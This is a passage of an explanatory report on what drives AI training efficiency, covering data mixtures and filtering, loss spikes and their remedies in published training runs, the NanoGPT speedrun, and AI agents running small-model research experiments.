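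They built this effect into a mixing law, fitted it to models with up to 7 billion parameters, and used it to choose the midtraining data for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion were active. The model averaged 53.2% on seven tests, compared with 51.4% using a mixture copied directly from small models and 49.6% using the best of many hand-designed mixtures. Copying therefore achieved about half of the mixing law's improvement over the best hand-designed mixture. Copying may lose less when the models are closer in size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture found on an 8-billion-parameter model still beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model.

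Larger models may also need less selective data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of raw web text with five filtered versions of it, and trained models on each one repeatedly. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long they trained. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. Large models could learn something even from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. This fits Reflection's finding that its larger trial models did best with a wider range of web pages than its smaller ones.

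Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens in a large web archive without filtering might become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP, about 300,000 times the compute of Beam's pretraining. Filtering still helps at smaller scales, so labs have reason to keep doing it now. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models learned more from several passes over a small, high-quality set than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one. A lab should expect to loosen its filters as its training runs grow, since the threshold that was best for the last model may be too strict for the next.

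Mixtures also fail to transfer because of repetition, which Reflection's engineers had to correct for in their short trials. Earlier research found that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new text, and that further repetition helps less and less. Suppose a lab has 1 billion tokens of excellent text and is planning a run of 100 billion tokens. If that text makes up 20% of the mixture, the model will train on it 20 times. In a trial one-sixteenth as long, the model would train on it only 1.25 times at the same share, so the trial overstates the value of a large share.

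In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured the error this causes and tested a remedy. They mixed web pages with a small set of high-quality Wikipedia articles and used a short trial to predict the best balance for a longer run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the prediction was off by 85 percentage points. When they shrank the Wikipedia set in proportion to the trial, much as Reflection had done with its data, the error fell to 10 points.

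The remedy made the prediction worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. A lab can also get an accurate answer without the remedy by running trials of two lengths and extrapolating the trend, but this took 19% of the final run's tokens, compared with about 6% with the remedy.

The same problem arises between model generations. If the next model trains on four times as much text and the supply of excellent text hasn't grown, keeping the old proportions would mean repeating the excellent text four times as often. *Olmix* therefore caps how often any source can repeat, and the cap has a large effect on the result. When Chen and colleagues tightened it, the share of pages about software development fell and the share of literature rose, because there wasn't enough of the more useful text.

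Finally, the best mixture depends on the model's purpose. Li, Gu and Zhang needed different mixtures for models meant to be strong in mathematics, code or factual knowledge. When mathematics was the goal, a model trained on a mixture copied from small models scored 44.8%, while one trained on a mixture adjusted for size using their law scored 49.7%. This gap was much wider than for the general-purpose model. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that tiny trial models become inaccurate for choosing mixtures to improve mathematics and code, because they train too little to learn those skills. A lab that shifts its focus from general knowledge to mathematics may therefore need new, larger trials.

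### Better data or better models?

The AI researcher Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the progress in training efficiency. His main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 although the two have almost the same architecture. He suggested testing this by training old and new model designs on old and new data. If he is right, skill in choosing data could matter more than the architecture changes that receive most of the attention.

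In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. Patel and Han trained models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests because they couldn't compare losses between models trained on different text.

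At the largest scale, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about twice as much as the recipe. The gains come to 51% a year for data and 24% a year for recipes.

When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, the improvement was 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is well below the 44-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the two separate gains. They describe the effects as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores can still overlap when measured in compute. As with the architecture changes in the MIT experiments, a lab that multiplied its separately measured gains would overestimate its total progress.

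The experiment may also overstate the importance of data. Even the largest of these runs was tiny compared with Beam's pretraining. At Beam's scale, filtering may matter less, as Mohri and colleagues found, and changes to the model may matter more. Patel and Han note that much research on models aims to keep very large runs stable and within hardware limits, which brings little benefit in a small run. The tests were also fairly easy and mostly about English prose. The Pile, for example, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because its code, patents and scientific papers were little help with such questions.

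*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by Hans Gundlach, who was first author on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, puts more weight on how developers use their data. It examines the engineer Andrej Karpathy's attempts to reproduce GPT-2 with a modern dataset. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with less than a third of the training tokens, and the smallest with less than a tenth. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten times or more, and had not known the best balance between model size and data. Gundlach estimates that better text alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4, and that better text and better use of it together were worth a factor of about 10 or more at some scales. He also gives a larger role to changes in the model and training method, which he estimates brought a gain of about 30-fold from 2019 to 2026. That figure comes from a public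 contest to train one small model as fast as possible, and some of the winning techniques may not work elsewhere.

Gundlach's explanation fits Karpathy's results better than it fits Patel and Han's. Patel and Han adjusted the balance between model size and data for every combination, so OpenAI's mistake didn't put the older datasets at a disadvantage. Repetition probably wasn't a large factor either. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that. A more likely reason for the figure of 12.0 is that modern filters favor text that resembles the tests. Gundlach raises the same possibility about Karpathy's results, since the modern dataset consists of educational web pages. Selecting such text does help a lab that wants the skills being tested, but the result doesn't show that the data is 12 times as good for everything.

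All the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are public, so the gains they measured are available to every lab. A lasting lead would have to come from data that competitors can't download, such as synthetic text, licensed collections and examples written by paid experts. Beren estimated in 2025 that two suppliers of expert data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs. Patel and Han didn't test such data, which could contribute more or less than the public datasets.

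## Training dynamics: what the logs of large runs record

A lab can use small runs to tune hyperparameters, compare architectures and choose data, but some problems appear only after a large run has been going for days or weeks. Engineers then have to work out the cause from the run's logs, which contain the loss and other measurements from every step. Most companies keep their logs private. A few groups have published them and explained how they dealt with each problem, so outsiders can check whether a problem solved in one run stays solved in the next.

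### Spikes, divergence and silent bugs

The most visible problem is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss. The loss often falls back soon afterward. If it doesn't, the run has diverged, and the engineers have to return to an earlier saved state. Warning signs tend to appear in the gradient, the list of numbers the optimizer uses to change each weight. *MSign* (2026) reproduced training collapse in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gradient grew exponentially just before each spike.

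A spike seems to need both a trigger, such as bad data, and a model that is already close to instability. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its OLMo 2 models, found that batches where spikes occurred often contained long stretches of repeated text. But the same text might cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or stop causing one after the engineers reshuffled the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an experiment in which a spike did not recur when researchers replayed its batches from a different saved state.

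Rounding can also cause problems in training. In the 16-bit number format FP16, the values just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so a running total that increases by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048. Training adds up huge quantities of small numbers, and errors that always go in the same direction accumulate instead of averaging out. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, which recounts a conversation with someone familiar with such failures.

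The hardest problems to find are silent bugs, software mistakes that make the model worse without making the loss curve look wrong. Engineers usually notice them only by comparing the run with another.

### How attention scores grow until training diverges

Researchers understand one cause of divergence well, and it involves the attention mechanism's relevance scores. For every token, the model computes two lists of d numbers, a query and a key. The score between one token's query q and another token's key k is:

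s = q · k / √d = |q| |k| cos θ / √d

|q| and |k| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, and θ is the angle between them. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

Suppose a model's attention gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, which produce weights of 73% and 27%. If all the queries and keys become three times as long, the scores rise to 18 and 9, and the weights become 99.99% and 0.01%. In effect, the model uses only one of the tokens. A small change in either score also affects the weights about 1,600 times less than before, so the gradient carries almost no information about how to correct the scores. As this happens in more of the model, training becomes unstable and can diverge.

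The usual remedy is QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before the model computes the scores. The most common version divides each one by its root mean square, which makes its length √d. The score is then √d · cos θ, which can't exceed √d, or about 11.3 when d is 128. The model also learns a multiplier for each entry in the queries and keys, so scores can go somewhat above this limit, but scaling up the original queries and keys no longer changes the scores.

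But QK-norm also removes information the model could use, because a longer query makes attention more selective and a longer key makes a token more influential. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the lengths of keys between tokens in small trained models. The loss rose by 0.188 in a model without QK-norm and by only 0.0001 in a model with it. At 7 billion parameters, though, the final validation loss was almost the same, at 2.90 with QK-norm and 2.89 without it. QK-norm also slows training. In *OLMoE* (2024), it prevented a large gradient spike but reduced the number of tokens processed per second by almost 10%.

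### Reproducing the problem in small models

Google researchers first described this growth of attention scores in an image model with 22 billion parameters, a size few labs could afford to study. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) showed that raising the learning rate produces the same failure in much smaller language models. Without QK-norm, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as the models grew, so a learning rate that is safe for a small model can ruin a large one. With QK-norm, even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal.

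The researchers also predicted the problem by measuring the largest attention scores in small models and extrapolating the trend. They concluded that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did when they trained it.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reproduced a failure in the model's output layer, where the scores for possible next tokens drift toward very negative values late in training. A small penalty called z-loss prevents this drift. By looking at other trends, the paper also found a little-documented problem with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each update by a measure of recent gradients plus a tiny constant, epsilon, which prevents division by zero. Gradients shrink as models grow, so the default epsilon eventually becomes large enough relative to them to make updates too small.

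Researchers can therefore find some large-scale problems by training small models, but only if they know what to measure. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, so their results don't show that small models can reveal every kind of instability.

### From OPT-175B to OLMo 2

An early public record of a large run is the daily logbook that Meta published in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The engineers had to restart the run dozens of times, mostly because of hardware failures. When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier saved state and lowered the learning rate, which kept the run going but did not remove the cause of the divergence.

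The Allen Institute looked for the causes of frequent spikes in its April 2024 model, OLMo-0424, whose gradients also grew slowly throughout the run. Larger models spiked more often, and the engineers concluded that training with this recipe would eventually diverge at larger scales. To compare remedies, they defined a spike score, the percentage of measurements at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. The table gives the gradient spike scores in three of their tests.

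| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of random starting weights in every layer, instead of smaller weights in later layers | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| QK-norm, plus normalizing each block's output instead of its input | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| No weight decay on the token embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |

The tests had different baselines, so the scores don't show which change matters most. In the test of starting weights, for example, the engineers shortened the warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually, to make the model spike quickly. QK-norm and the moved normalization gave good results only when used together. The engineers also removed documents with long repetitions, added z-loss and reduced epsilon a thousandfold.

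The published curves spike frequently for the old run and are much smoother for OLMo 2. The institute used the new recipe to train models with up to 32 billion parameters on up to 7 trillion tokens. It had therefore solved its problem with spikes, though nobody knows which of the changes were necessary for the large runs.

OLMo 2's engineers also had a new problem, which was that two versions of their z-loss code gave the same loss but different gradients, probably because of rounding. The difference didn't seem to affect the model's performance, but they still threw away the part of the run that used one version and retrained from the point where the two had diverged.

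### Kimi K2: clipping the weights

Moonshot AI found a problem with attention scores before the final run of Kimi K2. It wanted to use the Muon optimizer for its efficiency, but in a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model (9 billion active), the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), QK-norm could not be used because the model's attention design saves memory by never fully reconstructing the keys when the model is in use.

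The engineers instead developed QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads, and only a few had exploding scores. After each update, the method checks the largest score S in each head. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. For Kimi K2 itself, the engineers adjusted the method slightly to suit the model's attention design.

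Kimi K2 trained with QK-Clip on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest attention scores hit the method's limit of 100 early and fell on their own after about 30% of the run. QK-Clip may not keep training stable under harsher conditions, however. In *Musec* (2026), small models trained with it at very high learning rates still had an unsteady loss, and some failed to converge.

A remedy that works with one optimizer can also fail with another. OLMo 3 uses a form of QK-norm that rescales all of a layer's heads together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that copied this method but was trained with Muon, and its attention scores grew anyway. Rescaling the heads together limits only their combined size, so a few heads can still dominate. Rescaling each head separately stopped the growth. Wortsman and colleagues had already published the finding that separate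 rescaling worked better in 2023.

### Marin: a known remedy, adopted late

Marin is an open project that publishes its runs while they are in progress. Its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial model had both trained stably without QK-norm. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the team scaled up the 8-billion recipe. The new run had many more loss spikes from early on. The team tolerated them at first because the loss recovered quickly and, according to Marin's working log, the model was doing far better than the project's other models for the same compute.

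Marin's retrospective lists the engineers' attempts to stop the spikes. They limited the size of gradients more tightly, then limited the size of updates, then skipped suspicious updates. At best, these measures made the spikes milder. After 80,000 steps, or 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became unmanageable. Rebuilding the optimizer's stored history helped for a few thousand steps. The engineers then tried Muon, but the loss eventually began to climb.

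Finally, the team added QK-norm and resumed training from the weights saved at step 80,000. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. The team had known about QK-norm from the start and blames leaving it out on "some hubris" from its stable earlier runs. A high learning rate may also have contributed to the spikes, since its peak was nearly five times the rate the *K2-Horizon* team used for a model of about the same size. Marin notes that Meta trained larger Llama models without QK-norm, so better-tuned settings might have made it unnecessary.

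Two problems appeared in the last phase of training. The model did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The training data turned out to include the test questions in an unusual format, and learning that format made the model worse at the standard one. The engineers had already removed the file containing these questions from their data processing, but an old copy remained on the cluster. Their shuffling method had also grouped similar documents together, which made the training loss shift suddenly while the loss on text held out of training did not.

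The team repeated the whole 1.07-trillion-token phase with better shuffling and different mathematics data. Both problems disappeared, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

One lesson did carry over from Marin's first model. Late in the 8-billion-parameter run, the loss started to rise because the output layer's weights had become very large. The log *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* shows that adding z-loss fixed this. The team used z-loss from the start of the 32-billion-parameter run, and the retrospective on that run doesn't report the problem.

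### How SmolLM3's developers found a silent bug

Hugging Face's engineers had tested their choices for SmolLM3 on full-size models trained on 100 billion tokens. The real run used 11 trillion tokens, and training slowed sharply within hours of the start. The full dataset took up 24 terabytes, too much for the shared storage system, which was moving parts of the data elsewhere and fetching them back during training. The engineers copied the dataset to the local drives of every machine and kept a spare machine ready with its own copy.

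The slowdowns continued. The engineers could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. When they cut the planned length from 3.2 million steps to 32,000, the slowdowns became milder. The cause was a new data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. It built an index that grew with the number of steps. The engineers replaced it with the loader they had used for SmolLM2.

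The loss then became noisier because the old loader read long documents from start to finish, so one poor-quality file could fill an entire batch. The engineers recognized the pattern from a bug they had fixed years earlier and reshuffled the data in about an hour.

The relaunched SmolLM3 run looked healthy for two days, but at around 1 trillion tokens it was doing worse on tests than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion. The team could make this comparison because it had kept copies of SmolLM2 from different points in its training. SmolLM3's loss was still falling, and nothing in the logs suggested a fault.

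The engineers had already tested almost every difference between the two models. The most obvious one left was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights between GPUs. SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed two. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without this splitting, and the split version did worse. Both GPUs were using the same random seed, the number that determines the random starting weights, so the two halves of each layer started out correlated. The engineers fixed this by giving each GPU its own seed.

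The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor results, then restarted training from the beginning. Without the fix, the engineers expected the model to end up about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. Their earlier full-size experiments had also used tensor parallelism, but the results had seemed reasonable. Those experiments compared versions of SmolLM3 that all had the same bug, so the team could tell which version was better but needed a comparison with an older model to see that all of them were worse than they should have been.

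Together, the ablations, the restart and the debugging used 58% as many GPU-hours as SmolLM3's main run.

### Predicting the loss before the run starts

A lab with no older model to compare a run against can use a forecast instead. In spring 2026, Marin started training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, using about 10^23 FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the team published a predicted final loss of 2.252 before training began. The actual final loss was lower. A published forecast is better evidence than a curve fitted afterward, because the team couldn't adjust it to match the result. A forecast could also expose a bug like SmolLM3's, which leaves the loss curve smooth but too high.

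*K2-Horizon* tested a way of predicting the whole curve. Its developers trained four models with about 4 billion to 36 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, and scaled the hyperparameters by the same rules. The rescaled loss curves were nearly identical, even though only one model was a mixture of experts. A lab could therefore use a finished small run to see what a healthy large run should look like at each stage. But a bug that affects every model equally might not change the shape of the curve, so the lab would still need a forecast of the loss itself.

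### Does each new scale bring new faults?

According to Patel's notes, a practitioner he spoke to thought that training runs can fail in too many ways for a lab to deal with them all and then expect smooth runs. Even rounding errors come in many forms, and the practitioner expected new ones to keep appearing as runs grew.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes serious instability in training DeepSeek's newest models, the largest of which has more than a trillion parameters. The loss spikes came from extreme values in the expert layers, and the router that chooses between experts seemed to make them worse. Returning to an earlier saved state helped only temporarily, so DeepSeek limited the values inside the experts and added a routing change that switches on for a while after a spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after very long training,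 even in designs that mostly prevent ordinary spikes, so a short trial can't reveal them.

But large runs can go smoothly. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, had no spikes, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one in its pretraining run. Many of the faults in the published accounts followed a change in the recipe or the software, as the table shows.

| Fault | What was new | Smallest published test that showed it |
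|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3: storage overload | The full 24-terabyte dataset | None before the final run |
| SmolLM3: slow data loader | The loader, and a much longer run | One machine with eight GPUs, set to the full number of steps |
| SmolLM3: repeated random seed | Splitting layers between GPUs | A model with 1.7 billion parameters |
| Kimi K2: exploding attention scores | Using Muon in a large model | A model with 53 billion parameters |
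| Marin 32B: loss spikes | A larger model than the 8-billion one, with new settings | None, though researchers had seen similar problems elsewhere |

Only the storage overload came purely from size, and an engineer could have predicted it by checking how much space the dataset needed. The practitioner is right that new faults keep appearing, but a lab can reduce their number by changing less between runs. However, a lab that wants better models has to keep changing its methods. Muon, for example, made Kimi K2's training more efficient but also caused its instability.

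These few cases can't show how common each kind of fault is, particularly at the largest companies, which publish very little. The groups that do publish may also leave out embarrassing failures. When a lab changes several things at once, it is hard to know whether a particular remedy worked. *K2-Horizon*, for example, credits a new normalization method with making training much more stable. Its developers used the method in four models but not in the largest, which they rewound 40 times. This fits the claim, but the largest model was also ten times the size of the next largest.

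Avoiding faults saves a limited amount of compute. SmolLM3's restart and debugging used 17% as much compute as its main run, and Marin repeated a phase that made up about a seventh of its training tokens. A lab that made no such mistakes would save about that much on each run, and no more. Experience helps more when it makes larger runs possible, as it did for OLMo 2, or when it helps a team notice that a seemingly healthy model is underperforming.

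Remedies such as QK-norm and z-loss are public, so a newcomer can adopt them without first having a failed run. Results from earlier models, like the ones that exposed SmolLM3's bug, used to be harder to get. But *K2-Horizon* released 380 saved states from its six models along with the training logs, so a lab training its first model can now compare its progress with theirs.

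## Long series of small experiments, by people and by AI agents

A lab gets only a few large runs a year to learn from. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, a full training run takes less than 90 seconds, and contestants have been improving the same small model since 2024. They publish the code for every record, so outsiders can follow how lessons add up over dozens of records.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

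The task is to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27. Contestants train on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using eight H100 GPUs, and the fastest time wins. The starting code, by Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Wang (2026) reports that in June the AI company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, 35 times as fast as the starting code. Renting the eight GPUs costs about $24 an hour, so the cost of a run has fallen from $18 to about 50 cents.

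Each contestant starts from the latest record, so the gains multiply, as separately tested gains often don't.

The third record introduced one of the most important changes, the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot AI later used to train Kimi K2. The twelfth record adopted FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently, and gained 30% in speed. Other early records added methods that researchers had already published, such as rotary word positions and QK-norm. One later invention, Bigram Hash Embedding, gives the model extra learned information about each pair of neighboring tokens.

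METR classified all the records with the help of an AI system. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a further factor of 3, and ideas invented for the contest by a further 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. METR also judged how obvious each idea was, and the changes it rated as needing little or moderate expertise account for a speedup of about 21 times, out of 31 times in total.

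So the contestants got most of their speedup by catching up with published research. A large total speedup can mainly reflect a weak starting point. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, for example, describes a similar contest for models that analyze tables of data, where the record is already 81 times as fast as the original code.

### Fast progress, a plateau and smaller steps

On a logarithmic scale, the first 20 records, set by January 2025, account for nearly four-fifths of the speedup achieved by March 2026. They improved the time by an average of about 15% each, and the next 57 by about 1.3%. New records came more often in the later period, which partly made up for their smaller size.

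Progress hasn't slowed steadily, though. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by the autumn. One reader commented on the post that they had thought the contest had reached its limit. The table shows the approximate speedup in each period, converted to an annual rate.

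| Period | Record at the start and end | Speedup at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 58 times |
| January to July 2025 | About 3 minutes throughout | Close to 1 (no change) |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 3 minutes to 86 seconds | 3 times |
| March to June 2026 | 86 seconds to 77 seconds | 1.5 times |

In the eight months after June 2025, contestants more than doubled the speed of a model that dozens of people had already optimized, although results from the first half of the year alone would have suggested that the method was exhausted. The last row covers only three months, so it is too early to say whether progress has slowed for good.

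The records also leave out failed experiments. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record that three Yale students set in May 2026 as part of a class. After dozens of failed experiments, they found a change to the attention mechanism that let them shorten training by 30 steps, saving 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. Because most contestants don't report how many attempts they made, nobody can calculate from the records how the returns to experimentation have changed.

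### Fewer operations or faster software?

A contestant can save time by training the model with fewer arithmetic operations or by making the chips do the same operations faster. Only the first counts as a saving in training compute. Hans Gundlach's 2026 analysis of the contest used AI systems to estimate how many operations each record needed. It found that almost all the speedup came from fewer operations, and that everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

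Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year for a fixed model size and fixed data. This is much lower than the contest's own rate because it spreads a gain of roughly 30 times over the seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2. That is sensible for a contest that began with catching up, but it assumes that Karpathy's starting code needed about as many operations as OpenAI's original when trained on the same data.

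At around 10^18 FLOP, the MIT experiments on old and new components imply a gain of 1.58 times a year, almost the same as the speedrun rate. The agreement is partly luck, because the MIT figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to Transformers, whereas GPT-2 was already a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the MIT experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8 times.

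Faster software may also have mattered more before 2024, since Karpathy's starting code was already well optimized. METR compares Gundlach's estimate of the whole gain since 2019 with one by the economist Parker Whitfill. Gundlach and Whitfill both find that the number of operations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. But Whitfill estimates that training became 707 times as fast on the same hardware, while Gundlach estimates that it became about 75 times cheaper. So most of the disagreement must be about how much software sped up each operation.

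### Tricks that work at only one size

Gundlach compared training curves for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the gains from the speedrun looked similar at both sizes, though slightly larger for the small model. The contest also has a track for a 350-million-parameter model, where most of the progress came from copying the small model's improvements in a single step.

Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small chatbots, provides another test, since many of its improvements came from the speedrun. In January 2026, Karpathy reported training a model for about $73 that matched the full-size GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests (quoted in Willison 2026). The original cost about $43,000 to train, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. By Gundlach's rough estimates, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 10, and better data and better use of it account for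 a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of about 20, or about 1.5-fold a year, which is close to the speedrun figure.

Because these comparisons test many changes together, they show that the package works on a larger model, but some of its parts could be useless there. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to work at larger scale. Gundlach points to tricks tuned to one model size, such as a special adjustment to the learning rate. These may do nothing or cause harm at another size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is also small by current standards. Even for Muon, the contest's most successful invention, careful studies give conflicting results on whether its advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow.

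Contestants can also fit their methods too closely to the contest's rules. Saving one second at startup would have improved the original time by 0.04%, but it improves a 77-second run by 1.3%. As runs get shorter, the contest increasingly rewards savings that would make no difference to a run lasting weeks, so Gundlach suggests measuring operations or training tokens instead of time.

Random variation can also make useless changes look like improvements. If contestants try 100 useless changes and accept any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about five will seem to work. On a newer track for comparing optimizers, entrants therefore have to show that their improvement is larger than the variation between random seeds. The risk of false positives grows when AI agents run thousands of experiments against the same target.

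### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy gave an AI coding agent a small language model and simple rules for experimenting on it. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* explains that the agent could edit only one file and couldn't change the data or the test. It made a change, trained the model for five minutes and checked the loss. If the loss had fallen, the agent kept the change and built on it, and otherwise it threw the change away. This allowed about 12 experiments an hour without anyone watching.

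Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's system, autoresearch, ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The average gain per change was about 0.6%, far below the 5% that Reflection treated as noise.

The agent mostly fixed oversights and adjusted settings. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, one problem was that Karpathy's version of QK-norm lacked a multiplier, so the model spread its attention over too many tokens. The agent also changed the starting weights, the optimizer settings and the weight decay schedule. The article says that the improvements transferred "seamlessly" to the larger model. Karpathy's result doesn't establish this, because he measured their combined effect, which could be positive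 even if several of them no longer helped.

The five-minute limit can produce changes that don't transfer to longer runs. Garry's List reproduces the log of another autoresearch run, in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83. The first halved the batch size, which allowed more updates in five minutes. In StepFun's formula for choosing hyperparameters, the best batch size grows with the amount of training data, so copying this setting into a long run could make that run worse.

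In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code. The agent then changed the architecture and did more tuning, and the time fell to about 1.65 hours. Access to other people's discoveries therefore helped the agent almost as much as its first 700 experiments had.

### From copying records to setting them

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce someone else's discoveries. It turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks, each of which gave an agent the code for one record and required it to match the speed of the next. The researchers could also give the agent hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a scientific paper. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

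Within months, agents were helping to set new records. METR found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that the contest's official history credits jointly to a person and an AI agent. None involved a deep new idea, but METR points out that many recent human records didn't either. One agent, Station, found a bug that made the software ignore a setting for the attention window. Human contestants had missed it for months, although all the code was public.

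The company Prime Intellect then tested what agents could do with more compute. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on the optimizer track, where contestants keep the model and data fixed and try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The two agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

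The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but much worse at inventing new ones. In one phase of the experiment, the engineers required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The winning recipe depended on a method called Contra-Muon, which a human contestant had published during those two weeks. Claude Code found the method only because the engineers had restarted the agent, which made it check the latest submissions.

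Some of the agents' mistakes resembled those of human researchers. They sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, an error that had made AdamW look worse than it was in many papers. They also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. When the engineers had Claude Code remove components and retune some settings, the agents' record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final margin over the human record. People intervened about 100 times in all, usually just to check on progress.

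Prime Intellect used models from spring 2026 and calls its result a lower bound. In June, Recursive's AI-assisted work took the record on the main track too. In about a year, agents had gone from struggling to copy known improvements to finding new ones. It is still unclear how much of this work needed human direction.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Most research in a lab is less clearly defined than a speedrun, which has a fixed goal and a single measure of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

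The rate varied widely by type of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
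| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Monitoring is valuable because an unnoticed fault can waste days of training. But every experiment requires launching a run, and agents launched runs without help only about a third of the time. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

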